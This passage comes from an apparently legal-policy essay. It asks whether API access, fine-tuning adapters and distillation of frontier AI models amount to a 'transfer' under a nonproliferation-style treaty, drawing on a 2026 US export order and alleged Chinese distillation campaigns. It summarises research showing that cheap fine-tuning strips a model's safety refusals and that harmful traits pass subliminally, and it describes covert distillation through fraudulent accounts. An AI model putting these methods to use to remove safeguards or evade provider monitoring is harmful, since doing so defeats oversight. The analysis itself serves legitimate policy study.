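This reply is good but has two limits. The exclusion of object code applies only to foreign persons inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For a user in Toronto, the better argument is that no part of the model leaves the provider's servers. The reply is also weaker when a customer is actually distilling the model, because extraction is then more than a possibility. That might justify requiring a licence for that customer, but hardly for every user abroad.

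BIS's past advice also counts against the order. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which industry has read as placing remote use of software outside export controls. All three were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered remote access. This is weaker evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

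The essay's further suggestion that Anthropic might have used the exemption for widely disseminated software seems less persuasive. Huge numbers of people had used Fable 5, but none of them could download it. It would be odd to call a model published when the company's business depends on keeping the model's weights secret.

The essay also concludes that the department probably could not have relied on the control list, because the government had rescinded the entry for model weights in May 2025. The entry was in fact still in the regulations in June 2026, although it was not being enforced. Even so, it would not have helped the department much, because a control on weights would have affected some of Anthropic's engineers but almost none of its customers.

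Under the existing US rules, access to a model is probably not an export of it. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Andrew Reddie (2026) says that access to a capability crosses the border, not possession of a technology. BIS also has not written the June theory into a general rule, and its November rule on remote access covers chips, not models.

The June order would also carry little weight in interpreting a treaty. One government issued it under its own law, without giving reasons, and it lasted less than three weeks. Other governments could still cite it if the United States later argued that a treaty on transfer did not cover access.

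### Can a single answer be an export?

Rozenshtein suggests another way to reach a similar result. He separates three things the government might have wanted to control: the weights, the model's outputs, and any use of the running model. The US rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model tells a foreign user how to build a controlled cyberweapon, the answer itself may count as technology, and the user has received it.

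This avoids the difficulty about release, but it fits the June order poorly. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers, and that he named no controlled item the answers would help anyone make. Most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign use would have to be justified as prevention, namely that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

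Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the rules for both military and dual-use technology depend on what information contains, not on who or what produced it. A missile guidance schematic is just as useful to its recipient whether an engineer or a model drew it.

The article also reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, working with an expert on the military list. The testers asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to bypass safeguards. Every model produced information that the expert judged likely to be controlled, in at least one category of weapon.

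This is useful as a proof of concept, but the testers did not build anything to check that the answers were right. They also kept the categories secret, for understandable reasons, so nobody else can repeat the work. The work also doesn't show how often a model gives such answers.

Published information is exempt from the controls, but according to the article, this does not exempt everything a model produces. A model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that no single source contains, and a public chat service does not publish its answers, because each one goes to a single person. Both points seem right as responses to the common objection that models only repeat what is already public, but they mean that someone has to examine an answer before deciding whether it falls under the controls.

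Determining which of a model's answers need a licence is close to impossible at scale. It can depend on the technical content, the user's nationality and location, and what others have already published. An expert may need hours to classify one document, and users can lie about where they are. The article concludes that developers can't reliably classify answers as the model produces them, can't block every doubtful subject without severely limiting their products, and can't safely ignore the rules.

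Even if a model's answer counts as controlled technology, providing it to a user transfers only the answer, not the model. A treaty on cyberweapons or missile designs might cover that answer, but a clause that forbids the transfer of a model would not, unless its drafters wrote it to include outputs.

The US rules define an exporter as the person with authority to "determine and control" what leaves the country. The article identifies that person as the developer, because the developer decides who gets an account and what the filters block. If so, the developer still controls the model while it answers, which also makes it harder to argue that the user does.

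### Control over a model that someone else can switch off

Under US export law, whether access counts as a transfer depends on what passed to the user. Under a clause modelled on Article I of the NPT, it also depends on who controls the model, even if nothing has passed to the user.

The American definition of control from 1966 did not count a general approval given in advance as a veto. An API provider gives this kind of approval when it opens a customer's account. Software then answers the customer's requests automatically, without anyone at the provider deciding whether to answer each one. Read literally, the American definition would therefore have the strange result that every chat user has control over the model.

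A customer doesn't control a hosted model merely by deciding how to use it. A warhead has one use that matters, so whoever decides on that use controls the weapon. But a hosted model does millions of separate tasks, and each customer chooses only its own tasks. A customer can't change what others ask, alter the safeguards or keep the model running.

A provider's filters are also more like the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons than like approval in advance, because a filter that blocks requests for attack code enforces the provider's decision without a person present. A better test for a model is therefore whether the customer can use it for dangerous purposes when the provider objects.

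A provider can object by refusing a request or closing the account. The table shows how this applies to four hypothetical foreign customers. The fourth has the advantages of both the second and the third.

| | Chat user | State agency with guaranteed capacity | Customer with safeguards removed | State agency with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse a dangerous request? | The provider, through its filters | The provider, through its filters | Nobody beforehand | Nobody beforehand |
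| Who can end access? | The provider, at any time | The provider, by breaking its contract | The provider, at any time | The provider, by breaking its contract |
| Does the customer have control? | No | Not while the provider can stop it in practice | Probably not, if the provider watches closely | Probably yes |
| Would the non-assistance limb apply? | Rarely | Yes, if the agency is building its own frontier model | Only if it is building one for a state | Yes, if the agency is building its own frontier model |

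The chat user is the easy case. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off every Fable 5 user in one evening. It said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and all they could do was switch to another model. The order also showed that the provider's state can make the final decision about access, which matters because a treaty binds states, not companies.

Suppose the agency with guaranteed capacity reserves a fixed share of the provider's servers for five years, and the provider promises never to suspend the service. Under the 1966 American definition, a legal right could be enough for control, even without the practical ability. But the agency has only a right to sue if the provider breaks its promise. It has no right to override the filters, and the provider's government can still order a shutdown. The arrangement is a long-term supply contract and probably not a transfer of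 control.

The answer would change if the provider's government also signed the contract and waived its power to interrupt the service. That government would then have agreed in advance to let the agency use the model in circumstances nobody could foresee, including war. The agency would still depend on foreign servers, but the supplying state would have given up the decision that the 1966 definition was meant to protect.

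A provider can run the same weights with weaker safeguards for customers it trusts, as with Mythos 5. If it removes the safeguards altogether, the customer decides which dangerous tasks the model performs, and the provider can respond only afterwards, by closing the account.

Whether the provider's ability to end access is enough depends on how quickly it can act. Suppose a customer needs one afternoon to find a way into a power grid's control system. A provider that reviews its records once a week can end the customer's access only after the customer has what it wanted. If the provider watches in real time and can intervene within minutes, it keeps much more control over how the model is used. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards. A provider whose contract forbade it to keep or read any requests could not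 notice misuse this way.

The combination in the last column is the strongest case for calling access a transfer. The agency can use the model however it likes, and neither the provider nor its government has kept a realistic way to object. The weights have not moved, but the agency has nearly everything that control over a weapon gives a state, except the ability to take it away. The provider's government can still cut off access, but that power shouldn't count for much if the government has promised not to use it and could not use it in time. One could argue that control never passed because the power exists, but the same argument would apply to a warhead on a foreign base, which a state could take back by sending enough soldiers.

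Customers can also pass access on. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that the June order might cover foreign employees who used the models through internal tools, sales platforms or automated agents, without logging in to Anthropic. The same issue would arise under a treaty. If unrestricted access with guaranteed capacity gives a customer control, a company that obtains it and gives the login to a foreign ministry has made an indirect transfer, in the ordinary sense of a transfer through an intermediary. Passing ordinary chat access through several companies doesn't make it a transfer of control.

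A rule based on nationality would be hard to apply to such chains, and burdensome to apply even to direct users. Anthropic could exclude foreigners at short notice only by excluding everyone. HSF Kramer report that the company then changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on users' citizenship. For a treaty, regulating the few customers who receive special terms would be more practical than checking every user's citizenship.

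### What the non-assistance limb would catch

Most access that falls short of a transfer could still breach a ban on assistance copied from the NPT. In an AI treaty, this ban would cover helping a state that has no frontier models to make or acquire one. Whether access breaches the ban depends on what the access is for, not on who controls the model.

The agency with guaranteed capacity is therefore the most likely to fall under the clause. If it uses the model to write training software, prepare data and find faults in a large training run, the provider's state has helped it build a frontier model. Working filters would not prevent this, because none of that work has to look dangerous. The treaty would have to specify whether ordinary commercial service counts as assistance by a state, since governments rarely sell the service themselves.

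Public chat access would seldom fall under the assistance limb. Some engineers at foreign laboratories will use a public chat service to fix code, but the help is slight, and neither the provider nor its government will know about it. Under the NPT's wording, the recipient must also be a state, so helping a private laboratory would count only if the laboratory was working for one. If the limb covered unknowing help, a state that allowed any public AI service would be in constant breach.

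The assistance limb's main weakness is that it doesn't clearly cover help with using a model. If a customer uses a model with its safeguards removed to attack a hospital network, the provider may have helped with the attack, but not with making or acquiring a frontier model. The NPT had less need to cover use separately, because a state couldn't use a nuclear weapon that it had no means of firing, whereas a customer can use an AI model without having it. A drafter who wants to cover such use needs a separate rule on unrestricted access, because neither half of Article I clearly provides one.

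### What fine-tuning produces and who keeps it

Fine-tuning access lets a customer change how the model behaves as well as query it. The provider may screen the customer's examples for dangerous material before training an adapter on them. It then stores the adapter under the customer's account and combines it with the base model whenever the customer sends a request, so the customer never handles either set of weights. The provider can end the customer's use of the tuned model by deleting the adapter, closing the account or retiring the base model. A contract might say that the customer owns the adapter, but the adapter is of little use without the base weights.

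Even the adapter for a whole model is small enough to send easily. Take a matrix in the base model with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67.1 million numbers. At rank 16 (the width of the adapter's two thin matrices), the adapter for this matrix holds

$$2 \times 8{,}192 \times 16 = 262{,}144$$

numbers, or about 0.4% of the original. If the provider adapts 320 matrices of this size and stores each number in two bytes, the whole adapter takes up about 168 megabytes, while the matrices it modifies take up 43 gigabytes. Over a home connection of 100 million bits a second, the adapter would take about 13 seconds to download.

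Nobody can reconstruct the base model from the adapter, because 262,144 numbers are far too few to determine 67.1 million. So someone who receives only the adapter has not received any part of the model. But a provider can merge the adapter into the base weights and save the result as a single file. Anyone who receives that file has a complete, modified copy of the model, and the small size of the change does not excuse the transfer.

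### When an adapter might count as a transfer

Using an adapter that stays with the provider is a form of API access. The customer has shaped the model's behaviour but has no more power to keep the model running than before. But if the customer downloads the adapter and already has the base model, it can run the tuned model on its own machines for as long as it likes.

What the sender has transferred depends on what the recipient could already do. Suppose a ministry has downloaded a published model that falls below the treaty's threshold for a frontier model. A foreign company then sends the ministry a 168-megabyte adapter, trained on secret research, that takes the model above the threshold. The ministry now has a model that the treaty forbids anyone to give it, although no one sent it the whole model.

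Sending an adapter probably doesn't breach the transfer ban under the NPT's wording. The United States told its allies that the treaty banned the transfer of warheads but not of the missiles that carry them, and an adapter is at most a component. The ban on assistance applies much more clearly, since the company has helped a state to acquire a frontier model. But that ban doesn't cover help to private recipients or to states that already have such models. A drafter could close the gap by specifying that anyone who sends the last missing part of a model, knowing that the recipient has the rest, has transferred the whole model.

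Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous an adapter is, as it was for weights under the US control, because the data used to train the adapter may be scarcer than the computing power. A better test would compare what the model can do with and without the adapter.

An adapter is useless without its base model, just as an encrypted file is useless without its key, so the date that matters is when the recipient has both the adapter and the base model. A provider that lets a customer download an adapter for a closed model gives away little at first, but much more if someone later steals or leaks the base weights.

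### How much fine-tuning adds

The size of an adapter is a poor guide to its effect. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) compared adapters with full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. Adapters did as well on small and medium-sized sets of examples, and fell behind only when there was more to learn than the adapter could hold. When the training used rewards instead of examples, even rank-1 adapters (16,384 numbers for the matrix above) matched full fine-tuning.

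Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards cheaply. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The model then complied with requests it had been trained to refuse. Even harmless examples weakened its refusals somewhat. The model is old and providers have had time to improve their screening, so the price doesn't indicate what an attack would cost today. The experiment still shows why fine-tuning access deserves separate treatment, because a customer may use it to remove safeguards without the provider's agreement.

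It is less clear that fine-tuning can give a model abilities well beyond those of its base. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released. The researchers were testing their own company's model, and a result for one model in 2025 may not hold for later ones. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning mainly strengthens abilities a model already nearly has. If so, an adapter is most likely to matter to a treaty when the base model is close to the threshold, or when the provider's safeguards were the main thing limiting it.

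A provider that keeps the adapter can limit the second risk. Fable's classifiers check requests and answers separately from the main model, so changing that model's weights would not change them. If the provider runs the same checks on every tuned model, fine-tuning access gives the customer little more control than ordinary API access. If it turns the checks off for a customer who has trained away the model's refusals, that customer is in the same position as one given access without safeguards. A recipient who runs the adapter on its own copy of the base model bypasses the provider's checks.

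## When distillation might be a transfer

A customer who never receives a model's weights can still distill the model by training another one on its answers, and the provider can't switch off the new model. Whether this counts as a transfer depends partly on how much of the original model's ability the new model gains and on whether the provider and its government agreed to the distillation.

### How a student learns from a teacher

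In the fullest form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, of which there are often more than 100,000. Let $p(v)$ be the teacher's probability for token $v$ at some point in a text, and $q(v)$ the student's. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_v p(v)\,\ln q(v)$$

added up over every position in the training text.

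Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives 90% to Canberra, 7% to Sydney and 3% to everything else, while the student gives 60%, 30% and 10%. If "everything else" is treated as one token, the loss is 0.61. It falls to its minimum of 0.39 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

A customer with API access usually sees only the token the teacher picked, say Canberra. The student then trains on $-\ln q(\text{Canberra})$, which pushes its probability for Canberra towards 100%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, explains that most frontier models do not expose their logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. Providers have a commercial reason to withhold logits, which make a model easier to imitate. Even with the logits, a customer could not apply the formula directly unless both models divided text into the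 same tokens.

Text-only training pushes the student toward the same probabilities, but each answer gives it less information. If the customer repeats the question many times, the teacher will answer Sydney about 7% of the time, and the student's average loss over all the answers equals $L$. But it takes about 2,600 answers to estimate that 7% to within one percentage point, while the full probabilities include the figure directly. In practice distillers collect a few answers to each of many questions, so the student learns what the teacher usually says and much less about how probable each answer was.

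Distillation can pass on an ability even when the training data contains no examples of it. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which gave the method its name, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a small network on a large network's probabilities for images of handwritten digits, leaving out every image of a three. After they corrected one setting, the small network recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It could do this because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits included information about threes, such as how much a particular eight resembled one.

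### What the student gains

Early attempts to copy chatbots from their text alone were disappointing. Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models closed little of the gap with ChatGPT unless their training data had covered the task. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. The base models were also small and weak by today's standards.

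Distillation results improved once teacher models wrote out their reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba. The first was fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, prepared largely with DeepSeek's much bigger R1 model. The second was more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards correct answers.

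| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model beat the other model on every test and came fairly close to its teacher, R1. It learned only from text, as a model trained by an API customer would, although DeepSeek had full access to R1 and could see all of its reasoning. DeepSeek said that surpassing the teacher might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

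Whether distillation takes less computing power than ordinary training depends partly on whether the developer must also train the teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple trained students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on their teachers' full probabilities. When a suitable teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary training up to a certain amount of computing power, which grew with the size of the student. With enough data and computing power, ordinary training caught up. When the developer also had to train the teacher and wanted only one student, ordinary training was generally better. These students were far smaller than a frontier model, so the exact thresholds may not apply at that scale.

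*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) reached a similar result by measuring energy. Once the researchers counted the teacher's computation, ordinary fine-tuning gave better results for the energy used than distillation did, unless several students reused the same teacher outputs. Someone who distils another company's model avoids most of this computation, because the provider has already paid to train the teacher and the customer pays only for the answers.

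Those answers are cheap compared with training a frontier model. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable model. If each of 800,000 examples ran to 5,000 tokens, a set as large as DeepSeek's would cost

$$\frac{800{,}000 \times 5{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \$50 = \$200{,}000$$

before any discount.

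In two 2026 papers, small students kept most of their teachers' ability on narrow tasks. *StepGap* (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight student to spot missing evidence in chains of reasoning. The student kept 87% of the teacher's score, and training took $8 of API calls and two hours on one chip. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) combined five proprietary frontier models to predict which sentences in a document readers would notice. An 8-billion-weight student trained on the combined scores for 10,000 documents kept 90% of the five models' joint predictive ability and matched the best of them. A 150-million-weight student kept only 63%. Neither result means that a small model can acquire 90% of a frontier model's general ability, because each student learned a single skill. A much wider range of skills would matter for a treaty.

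General reasoning is harder to pass on. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on written reasoning from three commercial models. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 0.76% to between 51.75% and 54.78%, depending on which commercial model supplied the reasoning. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3.43%. On the harder MATH test, the best version trained on written reasoning scored 16.33%, compared with 11.25% for training on final answers.

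The teacher probably accounts for only a small part of the jump on GSM8K. Meta reported about 78% for its own tuned version of the same small model, so the model could probably have gained most of the ability without this teacher, and the untuned model may have scored low because it didn't answer in the expected form. The modest gains on MATH suggest that a weak student can't learn much from a strong teacher in a small training run. A laboratory with its own large base model is in a much better position to learn from one.

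A teacher can also pass on traits that its outputs do not visibly contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on them. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Teachers also passed on harmful tendencies in this way.

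The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. To help explain this, the researchers proved under limited conditions that if both start from the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the outputs are about. A laboratory that distils a closed model into its own unrelated model probably doesn't benefit from the effect. The effect could matter if a company privately fine-tuned a published model and sold access to the result, because a customer could then start its student from the same published weights.

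### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

American suspicions date back to at least 2024, when, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In a February 2026 memo to a House of Representatives committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities, according to later testimony by Mahmood.

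The same month, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged over 16 million messages with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. It reported that the companies were targeting Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools, and that DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

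The US government took up the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned in a memo of industrial-scale campaigns that gained AI capabilities at a fraction of the cost (reported in Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, he said he had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model" (The Straits Times, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*). He published no supporting evidence with the statement.

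According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Kratsios accepted that lawful distillation into smaller, more efficient models was an important part of open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration distinguished this common practice from covert, large-scale distillation, which it treats as theft.

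On 8 September the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core" of the companies' AI development strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

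Anthropic's second report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed two days later. It defines illicit distillation as an industrial-scale, covert effort to extract a model's capabilities and reproduce them in another without authorisation, and it attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The table combines counts from both reports with one from Anthropic's letter to two senators, which Tom's Hardware covered. Exame and Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* give the September figures.

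| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges alleged | Anthropic document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 | February report |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | February report |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million | February report |
| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | 28.8 million | Letter to senators |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | September report |
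| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | September report |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million | September report |

All of these figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months but differ by a factor of five, perhaps because Anthropic found more activity later or counted different campaigns. Also, not all of the exchanges are training examples. Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' questions to Claude and showed those customers the answers. The companies could save such exchanges for training, but the totals don't show how many they used that way.

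In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (27 July 2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and said the American threats of sanctions had no legal backing. The spokesperson also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations.

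Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private, according to a US official cited in a Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026). At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but told US officials they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no firm commitment.

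### How much distillation explains

Moonshot attributes K3's performance to changes in the model's architecture and denies that it came from distillation. Some Americans with no obvious reason to defend the company also doubt that distillation explains it. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not think K3's performance could "be explained away by distillation". Ball's view deserves some weight because OpenAI is one of the accusers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thought people overstated distillation's effect, and that it was becoming less important as training methods changed.

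The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable. Because of the US export order in June, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. That was too little time for Fable to shape K3's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns most of its general knowledge from huge amounts of text. But Fable could have contributed to post-training, the shorter stage that refines how the model performs particular tasks. The 12 million exchanges attributed to DeepSeek show how much a laboratory could collect in 14 days.

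Anthropic's September report gives Kratsios some support. It describes one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model and says Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, so the case presumably involved Fable. This is evidence that someone distilled Fable, but the claim that K3's success depended on that distillation is much stronger.

The quantities support the same conclusion, since the alleged campaigns were small by the standards of pretraining but very large by the standards of post-training. If Moonshot's 23 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens of output, they came to 23 billion tokens, about 0.15% of the 15.5 trillion used to pretrain its earlier model, Kimi K2. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would come to only 1.5%. But 23 million is nearly 29 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1.

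Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, drew the same distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expected measures against distillation to affect the post-training of intermediate releases in the near term, and limits on computing power to greatly affect the pretraining of the flagship models.

Later events suggest that distillation does matter. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, another Reuters report, cites people familiar with the companies who said that better safeguards had slowed both Moonshot and Z.AI. One said the safeguards had partly delayed GLM-5.5, which Z.AI had planned to release in November. Another said Moonshot had turned to distilling models from Google and Meta. The sources are anonymous, and the two effects are hard to separate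 because the companies were losing access to overseas chips at about the same time. Still, if Moonshot sought new models to distill after losing access to others, it presumably finds distillation useful.

The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy goes further than this evidence supports. A US official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. Distillation probably shortens the last part of the work for a laboratory that can already do the rest. A state with no large base model, few chips and no experienced engineers would gain much less from it.

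### Can an ability be transferred without the model?

Distillation transfers nothing that would count as the forbidden object under the NPT. The provider keeps the teacher model and control over it. The recipient usually supplies the student's base model, the computing power and most of the engineering. The recipient also controls the student from the start, so no one else has control over it to transfer.

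The first Soviet atomic bomb is a close parallel to distillation. It closely followed an American design that spies had obtained, which saved the Soviet Union a good deal of time. But the Soviet Union built the bomb itself, and nobody would ordinarily say that the United States had transferred a nuclear weapon.

Lack of consent matters here as it does with stolen weights. A provider whose customer secretly breaks the terms of service has agreed only to sell answers, so it has not handed over the model. If covert distillation were a transfer, the provider's own state would be in breach. The United States, for example, would be alleging its own breach whenever it complained about Moonshot.

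Distillation might count as a transfer because states would agree to a non-transfer clause to limit how many parties have certain dangerous abilities, and a student model that can attack computer networks as well as its teacher is just as dangerous. A provider's state might deliberately use distillation to give an ally these abilities without sending any file. The words "directly, or indirectly" seem at first to cover this, since the ally still gets the abilities, though by an indirect route.

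A non-transfer clause covers distillation only if "indirectly" extends the ban to substitutes for the model itself. The evidence favours a narrower reading, in which "indirectly" refers only to the route by which the model is transferred. Treating distillation as a transfer because the clause is meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would also be too broad, since a textbook, a research paper and an engineer who changes jobs can all pass on such abilities.

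Distillation comes closest to a transfer when the teacher and student share a base model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a published model on secret research and sells access to the result, and a ministry downloads the same published model and trains it on the company's answers. By the reasoning in *Subliminal Learning*, this may push the ministry's weights towards the company's, so the ministry could end up with a rough reconstruction of the company's adapter. If the company had sent the adapter itself, knowing that the ministry had the base model, there would be a good argument that it had completed a transfer. The argument is weaker for distillation, because the copy is approximate and the ministry did the training. But if the company arranged the distillation to avoid sending a file, a treaty body would have good reason to treat it as a transfer.

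Developers also routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. A developer that sends such a student's weights to a foreign government has transferred the student. The clause applies if the student is itself a frontier model, even if the developer does not share the larger teacher.

### Licensed, tolerated, covert and public distillation

The table applies the NPT's wording to distillation by an entity working for a state without frontier models. It assumes that the provider's state has promised not to transfer such models or assist in making them.

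| Case | Did the provider agree? | Is it a transfer of the teacher? | Has the provider's state assisted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed distillation | Yes, expressly | No, unless weights also pass | Yes, if the state supplied or approved the arrangement |
| Tolerated distillation | No, but it knows and does not intervene | No | Probably not by silence alone; yes, if officials acted to keep it going |
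| Covert distillation | No | No | No |
| Training on outputs already public | It allowed publication, or could not prevent it | No | Rarely |

Developers could license distillation under their present contracts. According to Reuters, Anthropic restricts the training of competing systems without its permission, and OpenAI's restrictions have exceptions. Suppose a developer in Canada sells a foreign defence laboratory 50 million answers for training, along with token probabilities and help from a team of engineers. The laboratory gains far more than an ordinary customer would. If the Canadian government approved the contract, it has helped a foreign state make a frontier model. If the developer acted alone, Canada's liability depends on whether the treaty makes it responsible for controlling its companies.

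Distillation can occur openly and be tolerated, as it would be if an American official read about it in a published paper and did nothing. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found researchers describing their use of American models in published work. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described building 10,750 bilingual training examples from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 model and using them to train one of Alibaba's models.

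A state that does nothing about distillation is probably not assisting it. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice held that complicity requires some positive action to supply aid, whereas a state breaches a duty to prevent by failing to act. The judgment concerned a different treaty, but the ordinary meaning of "assist" also suggests doing something. Officials who told a provider to leave a suspicious customer's account open would have acted. A state's inaction would matter more under a duty not to permit transfers, like the one in MIRI's draft, but only if the treaty required the state to stop distillation.

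One could object that a state which has known about large-scale distillation for years has in effect chosen to allow it. In 2026, American officials issued warnings, threatened sanctions and raised the matter with Beijing, yet Reuters reported in November that distillation was still not illegal. A treaty body would have to decide how much a government must do before it no longer counts as tolerating a practice, and the word "transfer" doesn't help to answer this.

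In covert distillation, neither the provider nor its state has helped willingly, so any breach is the recipient's. The recipient's state may not be responsible for it. The American agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, and Reuters found that Chinese policy encourages distillation in general but does not instruct companies to distil American models. Neither awareness nor general encouragement amounts to the instruction, direction or control that would make a private company's conduct the state's own. A treaty could avoid this problem by requiring each state to regulate the laboratories on its territory.

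Anthropic also alleged that some laboratories bought saved conversations from resellers. These purchases belong with the covert cases because the users had often not agreed to the sale. The reseller is an intermediary, but it passes on only outputs, so the sale is not an indirect transfer of the model.

Training on outputs that are already public is the form of distillation least like a transfer. The web contains a great deal of text written by AI models, and a developer that trains on the web will absorb some of it without choosing a model to distill. This is one possible reason a model might sometimes call itself by a rival's name, as K3 reportedly did. A company that posts ordinary answers online has no particular recipient in mind. But if a government published millions of worked solutions, chosen to help an ally train a frontier model, it would still be assisting that ally, even though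 the solutions were public.

### Where "manufacture" fits better

The ban on manufacture in Article II of the NPT fits distillation much better than the ban on transfer, because it applies to the party that builds the student. If the student is a frontier model, the recipient has made one, whether or not the teacher's provider agreed and whether the training data was licensed, stolen or public.

The negotiating history offers some guidance on when manufacture begins. William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a Senate committee in July 1968 that purpose mattered, and that the ban would cover building a prototype or making components that could be relevant only to a nuclear explosive. He spoke for one government, so his answer doesn't bind the other parties, but the test is sensible. Under it, collecting a model's answers would not by itself be manufacture,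 because the same answers could train a harmless assistant for a factory. Training a frontier student model on them would be manufacture, and plans showing this aim would be evidence against the state even before training finished.

A ban on manufacture still needs a definition of what the state may not make, and computing power is a poor one for distilled models. A student with 100 billion weights that trains on 150 billion tokens of teacher text uses

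$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{11} = 9 \times 10^{22}$$

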